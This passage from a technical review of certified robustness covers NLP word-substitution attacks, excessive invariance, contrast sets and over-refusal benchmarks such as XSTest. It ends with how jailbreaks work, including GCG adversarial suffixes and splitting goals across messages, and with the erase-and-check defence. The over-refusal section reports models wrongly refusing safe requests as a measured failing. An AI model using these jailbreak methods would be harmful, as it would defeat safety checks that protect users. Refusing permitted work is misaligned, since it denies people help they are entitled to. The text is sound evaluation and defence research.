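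When Li and colleagues attacked their own version of SAFER with TextFooler on IMDB, its accuracy fell to 39.5%. They had deliberately given the defender different lists from the attacker, and they averaged the model's scores over the random copies instead of counting votes, so the result doesn't contradict the certificate.

Attacks that take substitutes from a language model increase the mismatch between the attacker's words and the defender's list, because their candidates depend on the sentence. Chiang and Lee print 30 candidates from each of three sources for one occurrence of the word "sets". Counter-fitted vectors give words like "establishes", "gambling" and "toys". When "sets" is left in the sentence, BERT gives words like "announces", "declares" and "specifies", and only three of its candidates ("determines", "establishes" and "set") are also on the counter-fitted list. When "sets"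 is masked, BERT gives words like "google", "estimated" and "first", none of which are on the counter-fitted list, and neither are its other candidates.

### Counting how much of an attack a list covers

A defender can measure the gap for any attack that only swaps words:

1. Run the attack on a normally trained model and keep the texts that fooled it.
2. For each changed word, check whether the new word is on the list that the defender computed for that position from the original text.
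3. Report the share of swaps that are on the lists, and separately the share of texts in which every swap is.

The second share is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\prod_{i}\, \mathbf{1}\big[x'_{n,i} \in S(x_n,i)\big]$$

where $x'_n$ is the altered version of text $x_n$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the word is on the list and 0 if it isn't. A single unlisted word puts the whole text outside the set. If 70% of swaps are listed and they are independent, an attack with five swaps lies inside the set only $0.7^5 \approx 17\%$ of the time. For an IMDB review with 14 swaps, which is typical for TextFooler, the figure is 0.7%. Covering half of such reviews would take lists that contain 95% of the attacker's swaps.

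Swaps in the same text are probably not independent, since some texts consist of common words with good lists and others don't. If the lists contain 95% of the swaps in half of the texts and 45% in the other half, the average is still 70%, but coverage of five-swap attacks rises to 40%. It is therefore better to count the texts whose swaps are all on the lists than to estimate their share from the coverage of single swaps.

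Step 1 uses a normally trained model because attacks on a certified model would bias the coverage estimate. When a text has a valid certificate, an attack can succeed only by using a word outside the lists, so coverage is zero. If an attack succeeds on a certified text using only listed words, the likely cause is a mistake in the code or, for smoothing, one of the rare failures that its confidence level allows.

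Li and colleagues report that, for words known to both sides, the attacker's lists contained 73% of the defender's synonyms. Coverage is the reverse, the share of the attacker's words that the defender lists, and it can be much lower. If a defender lists eight synonyms and six of them are among an attacker's 50, the shared words make up 75% of the defender's list but only 12% of the attacker's.

### Tests against attacks with other lists

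Li and colleagues tested defences for BERT on AG-News stories and IMDB reviews. The attacker could change up to 30% of the words in a news story and 10% in a review. ASCC and DNE, which train on convex hulls, and SAFER normally use synonym lists. RanMASK and FreeLB++ don't. The table gives accuracy under attack, and only the first column gives the defender the attacker's lists:

| Model | News, TextFooler, shared lists | News, TextFooler | News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
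|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | – | 19.1% | 27.2% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| ASCC | 39.0% | 28.2% | 32.7% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| DNE | 44.9% | 28.7% | 42.4% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| SAFER | 46.6% | 31.8% | 39.3% | 39.5% | 38.5% |
| RanMASK | – | 37.9% | 49.5% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| FreeLB++ | – | 51.5% | 41.8% | 45.3% | 39.9% |

When the attacker and defender used the same word lists, the three list-based methods gained 20 to 28 points over standard BERT under TextFooler. When the lists differed, they gained only 9 to 13 points, so more than half of the benefit depended on knowing the attacker's words. Some of the benefit carried over even to BERT-Attack. RanMASK was the best defence against BERT-Attack on news stories, but SAFER beat it on IMDB reviews under both attacks.

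The developers of RanMASK, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, compared it with a version of SAFER that used TextFooler's own synonym table. Their results on AG-News depend heavily on how the smoothed model combines its copies:

| Model | TextFooler, averaged scores | TextFooler, votes | BERT-Attack, averaged scores | BERT-Attack, votes |
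|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 26.1% | 78.6% | 29.0% | 63.4% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 47.3% | 51.9% | 38.3% | 46.3% |
| RanMASK, 5% masked | 13.2% | 68.6% | 25.6% | 63.0% |

SAFER wins by a wide margin when the copies vote but loses by a wide margin when their scores are averaged. If every copy votes for the correct class before and after a swap, the vote doesn't change, so a greedy search can't identify which words matter. Masking 5% of the words certifies almost no changes, yet it reaches 68.6% with votes, so much of the apparent robustness probably comes from misleading the search. SAFER's result with votes also fell by 15 points when the attacker switched from TextFooler, which takes substitutes from a fixed table, to BERT-Attack, which generates them with BERT. BERT-Attack was the weaker of the two against standard BERT, so the drop probably came from words outside SAFER's list.

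Comparisons across tables can exaggerate the effect of lists. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack* that on IMDB a convolutional network trained with ASCC kept 77% to 81% accuracy under five synonym attacks, while BERT trained with ASCC kept only 34% to 35% under BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE. RanMASK, which has no list, fell from 71–78% to 33–37% in the same comparison, so most of the drop must come from the different networks and the strength of the attacks rather than from ASCC's lists.

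Attacks with different names may also use the same words, so this is worth checking. Bouri and colleagues describe three attacks that draw on WordNet, counter-fitted vectors and HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units. A convolutional network trained with interval bounds scored 75.9%, 76.0% and 75.9% under them on IMDB. Scores this close would be surprising if the attacks used three independent sources, so the tests may have restricted every attack to the same lists.

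Zhao and colleagues went further outside the lists by combining word swaps with changes the models had not seen in training. One attack rewrote each review with a different sentence structure and added irrelevant sentences, and the other added, replaced and deleted words. On Yelp, the interval-bound network, SAFER and Zhao's method scored 7 to 14 points below their certified accuracy against listed swaps alone, but on IMDB the gap was only 1 to 3 points. The attacks apparently didn't search for the most damaging rewrites and edits, so the small drop on IMDB is weak evidence of robustness to such changes.

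### The dispute over known lists

Zeng and colleagues argue that it is unrealistic to assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym table, because defenders can't restrict what attackers use. An attacker may allow up to 50 candidates per word, use BERT to generate new ones for each sentence, or misspell words instead. Li and colleagues agree, and recommend that tests of defences withhold the attacker's lists from the defender. This criticism is now standard, and *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* and its 2026 successor by Bouri and colleagues both repeat it, although their own guarantees cover a fixed number of near neighbours per word.

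Many unlisted words are missing because they change the meaning. Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted only 7% of BERT-Attack's replacements and 3% of BAE's as keeping the meaning, even when they could see the surrounding words. They also reran the attacks, requiring each new word to have a cosine above 0.5 with the original in the counter-fitted vectors, which is looser than the defenders' lists described above. BERT-Attack's success rate fell from 79% to 21% on news stories and from 93% to 50% on short business reviews. BAE's fell from 14% and 32%, respectively, to under 1% on both. Most of these successes therefore needed a word that no sensible synonym list would contain, and a model that changes its answer when given such a word may be right.

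This reply is stronger for meaning than for labels, since people still gave the correct label to 71% of BERT-Attack's texts in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. A sentiment classifier that fails on most of those texts is making real mistakes. Lists also leave out good substitutes. In the invented headline "Company sets date for vote", "announces" would be a reasonable replacement for "sets", but the counter-fitted candidates include "toys" and not "announces".

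Attackers and defenders could learn more by checking the labels of the texts that the defender's lists don't cover. Suppose an attack fools a model on 100 texts, the lists cover 17 of them, and people who haven't seen the originals confirm the old label on 50 of the other 83. The model got those 50 wrong, and the guarantee didn't cover them. The remaining 33 are faults in the attack, since people didn't confirm the old label. None of the comparisons above separates the two groups, so their low accuracies overstate how badly list-trained models fail.

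### What the remedies give up

A defender can make the lists longer by combining sources. *CluCERT* similarly draws replacements from WordNet, neighbouring word vectors and specialist vocabularies to create random copies for a language model. Longer lists cover more attacks but are harder to certify. SAFER with BERT certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews on its own lists. When Zhao and colleagues gave it the more complicated lists of Jia and colleagues, it certified only 69.20%, though they may also have required higher confidence. With those lists, SAFER's noise links many unrelated words, and Zhao and colleagues found that gaining robustness this way cut its clean accuracy from 96% to 82%.

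Ye and colleagues leave attacks with unlisted words as an open problem, but they suggest adding an "unknown word" symbol to every list. This would cover words that the model can't recognise, such as many misspellings in a whole-word model. It wouldn't cover the substitutes that BERT generates, because those come from BERT's own vocabulary.

The defender can also build each list from the sentence, using the same kind of language model as the attacker. Interval bounds still apply in principle if the defender computes the lists from the original text and then fixes them, but the guarantee then depends on one model and one way of querying it. For example, BERT's two lists of 30 substitutes for "sets" share only "announced" and "of". The lists may also include "bad" for "good", and filtering such words out brings back the problem of choosing thresholds.

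Context-dependent lists are also hard to use on live inputs, where the defender sees only the altered text. SAFER's proof assumes that if word A is on word B's list, then B is also on A's. A language model's suggestions for the altered sentence may not include the original word, so a certificate computed from the received text may not cover the original.

A distance can replace the list. Text-RS, the method of Zhang and colleagues, adds random noise to the word vectors and certifies every input within a radius

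$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two classes, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is about $1.28\sigma$. Any word close enough to the original is covered, listed or not. But five swaps of equal size move the input $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times as far as one, and a word that fits the sentence well can still have a distant vector.

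Certificates that limit only the number of changed words hold whichever words the attacker uses. RanMASK provides such certificates by hiding most of the text. With 90% of the words masked, Zeng and colleagues certified at least half of AG-News stories against any five changed words. Clean accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 96.2% when they masked 40%. On film-review sentences, certifying against two changed words lowered clean accuracy from 92.4% to 83.3%, and masking 90% reduced accuracy to chance. On sentence pairs, where they masked only 15%, accuracy under BERT-Attack rose from 0.6% to 5.8%.

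The five-word figure may be slightly optimistic. The proof depends on the model's accuracy on masked copies that show at least one of the attacked positions. Zeng and colleagues substitute its accuracy over all masked copies, after checking that the two are close for randomly chosen positions, but an attacker would choose the positions that matter most. This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues measured a median of four for RanMASK on news stories. Their method, CERT-ED, was more accurate than RanMASK under BERT-Attack, TextFooler and DeepWordBug on every dataset, by up to 8.8 points.

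These certificates also cover too much. Zeng and colleagues state their theorem for altered texts that stay similar to the original, but their proof never uses the similarity, so the guarantee also holds when someone changes "good" to "bad". The attacker they have in mind can't be expected to keep to a synonym table, but such an attacker could also insert a word, which RanMASK's guarantee doesn't cover.

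The coverage count also lets us compare lists directly with limits on the number of changes. A limit covers an attacked text if the certified radius is at least the number of swaps. For news stories and attacks with five swaps, RanMASK's certificate covers about half of the texts, whichever words the attacker uses. Lists containing 70% of the attacker's words cover about 17% if the swaps are independent, and 40% in the uneven example above. For IMDB reviews with 14 swaps, the lists cover under 1% if the swaps are independent, and a certificate with a median radius of two covers hardly any.

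## Testing for models that ignore changes they should notice

Excessive invariance means that a model keeps its answer when an edit changes the correct answer. The attacks described so far can't reveal it, because they look for edits that change the prediction. A certificate that still holds when someone changes "good" to "bad" can prove that a model is wrong, because it guarantees the same prediction for both texts.

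Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer to a text $x$ and $O(x)$ the answer that people would give. If the model is right on $x$, an altered text $x'$ in the perturbation set can expose two kinds of error:

$$\text{too sensitive: } f(x') \neq f(x),\; O(x') = O(x) \qquad \text{too invariant: } f(x') = f(x),\; O(x') \neq O(x)$$

A model can wrongly change its answer when an edit leaves the correct answer the same, or wrongly keep its answer when an edit changes the correct one. Robust accuracy counts the first as a failure and the second as a success. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) point out that a model that gives every input the same answer never makes the first error, but makes the second wherever the correct answer changes. Accuracy on unaltered inputs exposes this extreme case, but not milder ones.

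### Why no distance limit prevents both errors

In the invented review "The plot is never dull", changing "never" to "often" reverses the label with one word. The paraphrase "There isn't a boring minute in the story" keeps the label but shares almost no words with the original. If a perturbation set allows any one-word change, a model that labels the original correctly and gives every review in the set the same label must also call "The plot is often dull" positive. It may still misjudge the paraphrase. Raising the limit until the set includes the paraphrase also adds many more reversed reviews. For a model that labels the original correctly, a valid CERT-ED certificate for a single edit would prove that the model gets "The plot is often dull" wrong.

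Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state the condition under which robustness training can't make a model ignore changes it should notice. Every input with the same correct answer as $x$ must be closer to $x$ than every input with a different answer. They also prove that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the task, since one labelled example per class would then be enough to classify everything. The nearest example would always have the right label.

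This argument applies to perturbation sets that use a simple distance as a stand-in for meaning. It doesn't rule out every set, since a short list of rewrites that people have checked may contain none that change the label. It also doesn't show that reducing one error must increase the other. The evidence for that comes from experiments, and those of Tramèr and colleagues were on images.

In one study, researchers altered images of handwritten digits, either automatically or by hand, to make each one more like the most similar image of a different digit. They changed no pixel by more than a fixed amount, then asked forty people to label the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automated edits changed the label people gave in 37% of cases, and the manual edits did so in 88%.

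One network was proven to be at least 87% accurate against all changes of that size. It agreed with people on 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the hand-made ones, about what a model that never changed its answer would score. The proof was mathematically correct, but it relied on the assumption that the correct label never changed.

An undefended network gave the new label for 33% of the examples in which changes of up to 0.3 had altered the human label, while a network trained against changes of that size never did. Training against larger changes made networks worse on these examples. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but those networks still did worse than the undefended one.

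Excessive invariance doesn't show up in ordinary test accuracy because the test data contain few examples that would expose it. The digits in the collection are centred and cleaned up, so a crude feature such as the number of bright pixels can help identify an 8 even under large changes. A model can rely on this feature and still score well because few of the test digits are ambiguous.

### Antonym swaps and balanced training

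Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, ran a comparable test on text. They used MNLI, which like SNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and question pairs from Quora, some of which are duplicates. Their antonym attack replaces one word with an opposite from WordNet and succeeds if the model keeps its answer. For example, BERT judged that "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles" followed from a sentence about employers still driving, and was 99.5% confident that it still followed after the attack changed "Employers" to "employee".

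They left out pairs whose label probably wouldn't change when a word was swapped for its antonym, such as questions that weren't duplicates to begin with. They then trained BERT in four ways, including SAFER, which replaces words with random synonyms, and a gradient-guided method, which attacks the model during training and adds the resulting examples to the training data.

| Training | MNLI: clean accuracy | MNLI: synonym attack succeeds | MNLI: antonym attack succeeds | Quora: synonym | Quora: antonym |
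|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Gradient-guided | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

SAFER's training made BERT much harder to fool with synonyms but more likely to ignore antonyms. Clean accuracy on MNLI barely changed, so testing only clean accuracy and synonym attacks would have shown a clear improvement.

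The effect is modest, though. Most of the antonym failures already occurred after normal training, and SAFER added about six points. The gradient-guided method didn't increase them with BERT but did slightly with RoBERTa. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of swapping an antonym, SAFER's training made models worse on Quora but not significantly worse on MNLI. The trade-off therefore seems to depend on the training method and the kind of change.

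The synonym lists may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues describe them as nearest neighbours in GloVe. Unless they used counter-fitted vectors, the lists probably contained some antonyms, and training would have directly taught the model to ignore the change when a word was replaced with its antonym.

The absolute success rates are less reliable than the comparison between rows. The attack tries one word after another until it finds a swap that leaves the model's prediction unchanged, but some swaps don't change the correct answer either. Chen and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says the weather is great and "we should go out and have fun". If "great" is changed to "bad", the sentence still implies an outdoor activity. They don't report how many of their successful swaps would change the label a person gives.

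Balanced training uses both kinds of change. For each text $x$, it creates a synonym version $x_s$ and an antonym version $x_a$, and adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x, x_s) - d(x, x_a) + m\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, $m$ is a margin and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if the antonym version is at least $m$ further from the original than the synonym version. Training therefore makes the distances between representations better reflect differences in meaning.

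On MNLI, this cut the success rate of antonym attacks from 57.5% to 34.3%. Synonym attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time, which is less often than after normal training but more than twice as often as with SAFER. The antonyms in both training and testing came from WordNet, so the gain may not extend to other changes of meaning, such as a different number or date.

### How to write a contrast set

Automatic antonym swaps work only for tasks where an opposite word usually changes the label. A contrast set replaces them with small changes written by experts. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that the people who built a dataset also write its contrast set:

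1. List the abilities that the dataset is meant to test. For questions about the order of events, these might include tense and words such as "before".
2. Draw examples at random from the test set.
3. Change each one slightly so that the correct answer changes, and keep everything else, including any accidental patterns. In a sentence about a colonel whose career followed a normal course "once" she became an astronaut, changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of events.
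4. Don't look at a model's answers while writing. Otherwise the examples will reflect the weaknesses of that model.
5. Record which ability each change tests, so that errors can be sorted later.
6. Ask experts who didn't write the changes to answer both versions.

The score is the share of groups in which the model gets everything right:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\prod_{(x',\,y')\in C(x_n)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y'\big]$$

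The set $C(x_n)$ contains the original example $x_n$ and its altered versions, each with its own correct answer $y'$. A model that ignores the changes fails every set, even if it answers all the originals correctly.

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets. Most examples took one to three minutes each, so a thousand took between 17 and 50 hours. The models they tested were at or near the best of the time, and scores fell on all ten datasets. These are five of them:

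| Task | Original test | Altered examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of IMDB reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Questions that need arithmetic or counting | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Whether a sentence fits two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| What a phrase such as "with forks" refers to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The largest drop was 25.7 points, on the arithmetic questions. Consistency falls as groups get larger, even for a model that makes errors at random. Each IMDB group has two reviews, so independent errors would give a consistency of about $0.938 \times 0.842 = 79\%$, close to the 77.8% observed. The last row is more informative because there were only two reasonable answers for each phrase, so a consistency of 17.3% means the program almost always gave the same one whatever the phrase contained.

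Models may score lower on altered examples partly because some of those examples are harder. Experts scored 94.3 on original IMDB reviews and 93.9 on altered ones, but their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref, a reading comprehension task. The model's score on Quoref fell from 70.5 to 55.4, so extra difficulty could explain almost half of that drop.

A contrast set can reveal a model's failures, but passing one, like withstanding an attack, doesn't prove that the model is reliable. The set contains only a few variations of each original text, and the model may fail on others. The experts who write the set also choose which changes to test, and they may miss one that the model ignores.

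### Minimal pairs for large language models

The advice to build tests without models has become harder to follow, because language models now write and check many tests. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) had three language models check pairs of sentences in which one is meant to be grammatical and the other not. It used 348 English pairs and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French for which every human judgement is public. As the title states, using language models to select pairs makes the test easier for language models, presumably because it removes pairs on which models disagree with people.

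Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 base questions and four variants of each, and checked them by hand. One variant reverses the answer, for example by changing "Is the ground wet?" to "Is the ground not wet?" The other three keep the answer the same, for example by adding a double negation. A model passes a family of questions only if it answers all five correctly.

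GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but passed only 86.6% of the families. GPT-5.4-mini had the same accuracy on base questions but passed only 60.3% of the families. These pass rates are not evidence of excessive invariance, because the models scored between 92% and 99% on the reversed questions. GPT-5.4-mini scored lowest, at 72.4%, on a rewrite that keeps the answer, which turns "if it rains, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". Family scores need this breakdown because they combine errors from ignoring changes that matter with errors from reacting to changes that don't.

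Models seem more likely to ignore a change when the original is familiar. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) had a language model edit 50 LeetCode programming problems by swapping words that decide the task, such as "max" and "min". They ran the programs written for the edited problems on the original tests. A program that passed had solved the old problem, so they counted a failure as a sign that the model had noticed the edit. By this measure, 54% of the programs adapted to the change.

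That probably overstates how often the models noticed the edit, because they also failed 8% to 15% of the unedited problems. If answers that ignored the edit passed the old tests at the usual rate, only 46% to 50% of answers adapted to it. But some edits may not have changed the task, and the function's name often still described the original one. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced the name with a neutral word, the share of programs that passed the old tests fell from 46% to 34%. The models date from mid-2025. Versions that reasoned before answering did no better.

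In *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrites a maths problem so that the original answer becomes a given and one of the original numbers becomes the unknown. Open-weight models gave the old answer to the rewritten problems in 0.2% to 2.9% of cases, and in 5.7% for a cruder version that left the old question in the text. The rate was generally higher for older benchmarks, which is consistent with models having memorised some answers, though the researchers had no access to the training data.

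Reversed problems also worked as training data, rather like the antonyms in balanced training. In 17 of 24 comparisons, models trained on 1,000 school maths problems and their reversals beat models trained on the original problems twice. Most of the gains were only a point or two.

Checking whether a model's own answers are consistent is a weaker test. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then to answer it. Models sometimes answered the original correctly but didn't choose "none of the above" after the edit. Without an outside label, the test can't show whether the edit or the second answer was wrong. In a medical setting, the more self-consistent models also repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had confirmed.

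A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers to 75.3% of pairs of equivalent ordering problems at one level of difficulty. Corrected for chance, its agreement averaged zero across all levels. The choice of benchmark can also make the problem hard to detect. According to *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), much of MNLI can still be solved after the words a reader would need are removed. Every language model tested scored 93% to 98% on new items without the cues that make this possible, so the models could make the inference, but their MNLI scores don't establish whether they did.

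### Paired prompts for over-refusal

Safety training creates a form of this error. A chatbot might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, just as it refuses to explain how to kill a person, even though the right response is different. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?", and 200 unsafe counterparts made by editing the safe questions as little as possible.

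The test needs both safe and unsafe questions, because a model that never refuses would be perfect on the safe ones and a model that always refuses would be perfect on the unsafe ones. Subtracting the refusal rate on safe questions from the rate on unsafe questions gives zero for both of these models and 100 for an ideal one. The table counts partial refusals as refusals. Its last row comes from *PsychoSafe* (2026), which trained a model to refuse in a psychologically informed way.

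| Model | Refuses safe questions | Refuses unsafe questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 59.6% | 100% | 40.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.6% | 36.0% | 34.4 |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 18.8% | 96.5% | 77.7 |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 99.5% | 91.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, PsychoSafe training | 3.6% | 17.0% | 13.4 |

The first four rows describe models from 2023 and are out of date. Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to an over-reliance on words such as "kill", which may have appeared mostly in dangerous requests during safety training. A low rate of false refusals can mislead, because a model that rarely refuses safe questions may also answer unsafe ones. Before the PsychoSafe training, the Qwen model in the last row refused only 59.0% of the unsafe questions.

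Researchers often use only XSTest's safe questions. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), which audits 21 models for both false refusals and harmful compliance, describes XSTest as not measuring harmful compliance, although XSTest includes 200 unsafe questions. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) measures false refusals on XSTest and four newer benchmarks, and unsafe answers on four separate ones. Separate benchmarks can show that a model refuses everything, but not whether it distinguishes two requests that differ by a word.

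Several newer sets also pair safe and unsafe prompts. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends XSTest to 580 prompts and makes some of the unsafe ones by removing what made the original safe. It also adds multi-turn conversations, since XSTest consists of single English questions. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) uses two other paired sets, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest. The commonly used OR-Bench has a "toxic" half and a "hard" half of safe prompts, but the halves aren't described as edits of each other.

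Grading can also introduce errors. Röttger and colleagues labelled every answer by hand, then tried simple text matching. It counted GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the answer began with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster". For Llama 2 with its original prompt, GPT-4 as a judge recorded refusals to 85% of unsafe questions, while people had found full refusals to 99.5%.

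Prompting recent models to reject more flawed problems can also make them flag more valid ones. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested models on flawed and valid versions of the same problems. With a different prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 14 of 20 flawed problems in one family, up from 2. In another family, the same prompt made it flag 8 of 18 valid problems, up from none. The samples are small, and most of these differences weren't significant after correction for the number of tests.

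Training on pairs may ease the conflict, as it did with antonyms. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) pairs prompts that name the same event or institution, where one asks for a factual explanation and the other asks the model to advocate or persuade. Adding these pairs to the training data sharply reduced false refusals on new prompts near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests, while refusals of harmful requests stayed high.

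## Deciding whether such a set fits jailbreaks

Every perturbation set described so far starts from an original text with a known correct answer. A jailbreak attacker starts from a goal, such as instructions that the model was trained to withhold, and any prompt that gets them will do. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, write the attacker's task as

$$\text{find } P \;\text{ such that }\; J(M(P)) = 1$$

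where $M(P)$ is the model's response to the prompt $P$, and $J$ returns 1 if the response is objectionable. Unlike the robust objective, this formula contains neither an original text $x$ nor a set $B(x)$ around it, so $P$ can be any text at all.

### What a bounded set assumes

A bounded set is defined by changes from an original text. A spammer has a message to deliver, and the filter sees altered versions of it. But someone who wants help with a crime can phrase the request in countless ways, and no single phrasing is the original.

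Keeping changes small also matters less here, because the person who types the prompt also reads the answer and has nobody to hide the changes from. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that the strings that jailbreak chatbots work even though people can easily spot them. Attackers who hide instructions in a web page or an email are a partial exception. They add to an existing text, and a reader might notice the addition, so a set of possible insertions describes their attacks better.

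A limit on length is hard to justify too. The harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test list, average about 16 tokens. The publicly circulated jailbreak prompts in a 2026 audit, described below, average about 400 tokens, most of which set up a story or persona. An attacker can also split a goal across several messages that each look harmless, so a limit on changes to one message doesn't limit the conversation.

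Finally, whether a jailbreak succeeded depends on the model's response. A film review has a correct label before any model classifies it, but a harmful prompt does no damage if the model refuses or gives a useless answer. The result therefore depends on the judge $J$, which sometimes misclassifies responses. When Robey and colleagues scrambled prompts heavily, the model often replied that the question made no sense, and several commonly used judges count such replies as jailbreaks.

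### Why a larger set doesn't help

The invented requests "Write an email that gets my grandmother to share her recipe" and "Write an email that gets my grandmother to share her password" differ by one word, but a model should help with the first and refuse the second. A certificate that the model refuses every text within one word edit of the password request also guarantees that it refuses the recipe request.

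A set that small still misses simple rewordings. "Gran won't tell me her login, so draft something that will change her mind" asks for the same thing as the password request but is 13 word edits away from it. Changing, adding or deleting 13 words can also turn the password request into any text of 13 words or fewer, such as "What is the capital of France?" A model that provably refused everything within 13 edits would therefore refuse every question of 13 words or fewer.

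The same problem came up with the film review "The plot is never dull". The paired tests for over-refusal measure how often a model confuses requests as similar as these two.

### Tuned suffixes, the best case for a bounded set

Some jailbreaks fit a bounded set. The Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack (GCG), published in 2023, leaves a harmful request unchanged and appends a string of mostly meaningless tokens. It tunes these tokens with the model's gradients, much as the search for universal triggers does. According to Kumar and colleagues, suffixes of only 20 tokens succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5, whose gradients the attackers could not see.

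Here the bare request serves as the original, and refusal almost always remains the right answer whatever nonsense follows it. A limit on length is also plausible because tuning is expensive. GCG's default settings use about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix. The perturbation set around a request $P$ is

$$B(P) = \{P + s : s \text{ has at most } d \text{ tokens}\}$$

The set still contains a few prompts that should be answered, for example a harmful request followed by "is what the scammer wrote; how should I reply?" A defence that provably refuses the whole set refuses these prompts too. This seems a minor drawback compared with refusing every short question.

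### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues prove a guarantee over this set with a filter that classifies prompts as harmful or safe:

1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until $d$ tokens are gone.
3. Treat the prompt as harmful if the filter flagged any of these strings.

If an attacker appended at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened strings is the bare request. The procedure therefore flags the attacked prompt whenever the filter flags the bare request:

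$$\Pr[\text{procedure flags } P+s] \;\ge\; \Pr[\text{filter flags } P]$$

This holds for every suffix $s$ within the limit, however the attacker found it. The certified detection rate is the filter's accuracy on ordinary harmful requests, so computing it doesn't require running an attack. The rate was 92% for a filter that prompted Llama 2 and 100% for DistilBERT, a small fine-tuned classifier, on 120 test requests. Without the procedure, 12 tuned tokens were enough to cut DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

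The guarantee is so strong because it is one-sided. One flagged string is enough to refuse a prompt, since people rarely try to get their own harmless prompts refused. If the procedure took a majority vote over the same strings, as randomized smoothing does, then with a suffix longer than half of $d$, the strings still containing part of the suffix could outvote those that expose the request. Kumar and colleagues show that voting can't certify more than $d/2$ tokens.

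The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. These are the counts for a prompt that is 40 tokens long when the defender receives it:

| What the attacker may add | Strings to check |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 611 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens, anywhere | 10,701 |
| Up to 6 separate tokens, anywhere | 4,598,479 |

The third count is $1 + 40 + 780 + 9{,}880$, the number of ways to delete zero, one, two or three of 40 tokens. DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt to cover six separate tokens, on test prompts that averaged only about 14 tokens.

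More checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless strings, independently, 21 checks would refuse 19% of harmless prompts and 10,701 checks would refuse nearly all of them. Shortening can also create a harmful string, as when "How do I build a bomb shelter" loses its last word. Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT to accept shortened versions of safe prompts, and the procedure then passed at least 98% of safe prompts with suffixes of up to 30 tokens. But they got those prompts by asking ChatGPT for safe and useful ones, which included questions about Marie Curie and Halloween. None of the examples they print is close to a harmful request, so the 98% figure is weak evidence about pairs like the recipe and the password.

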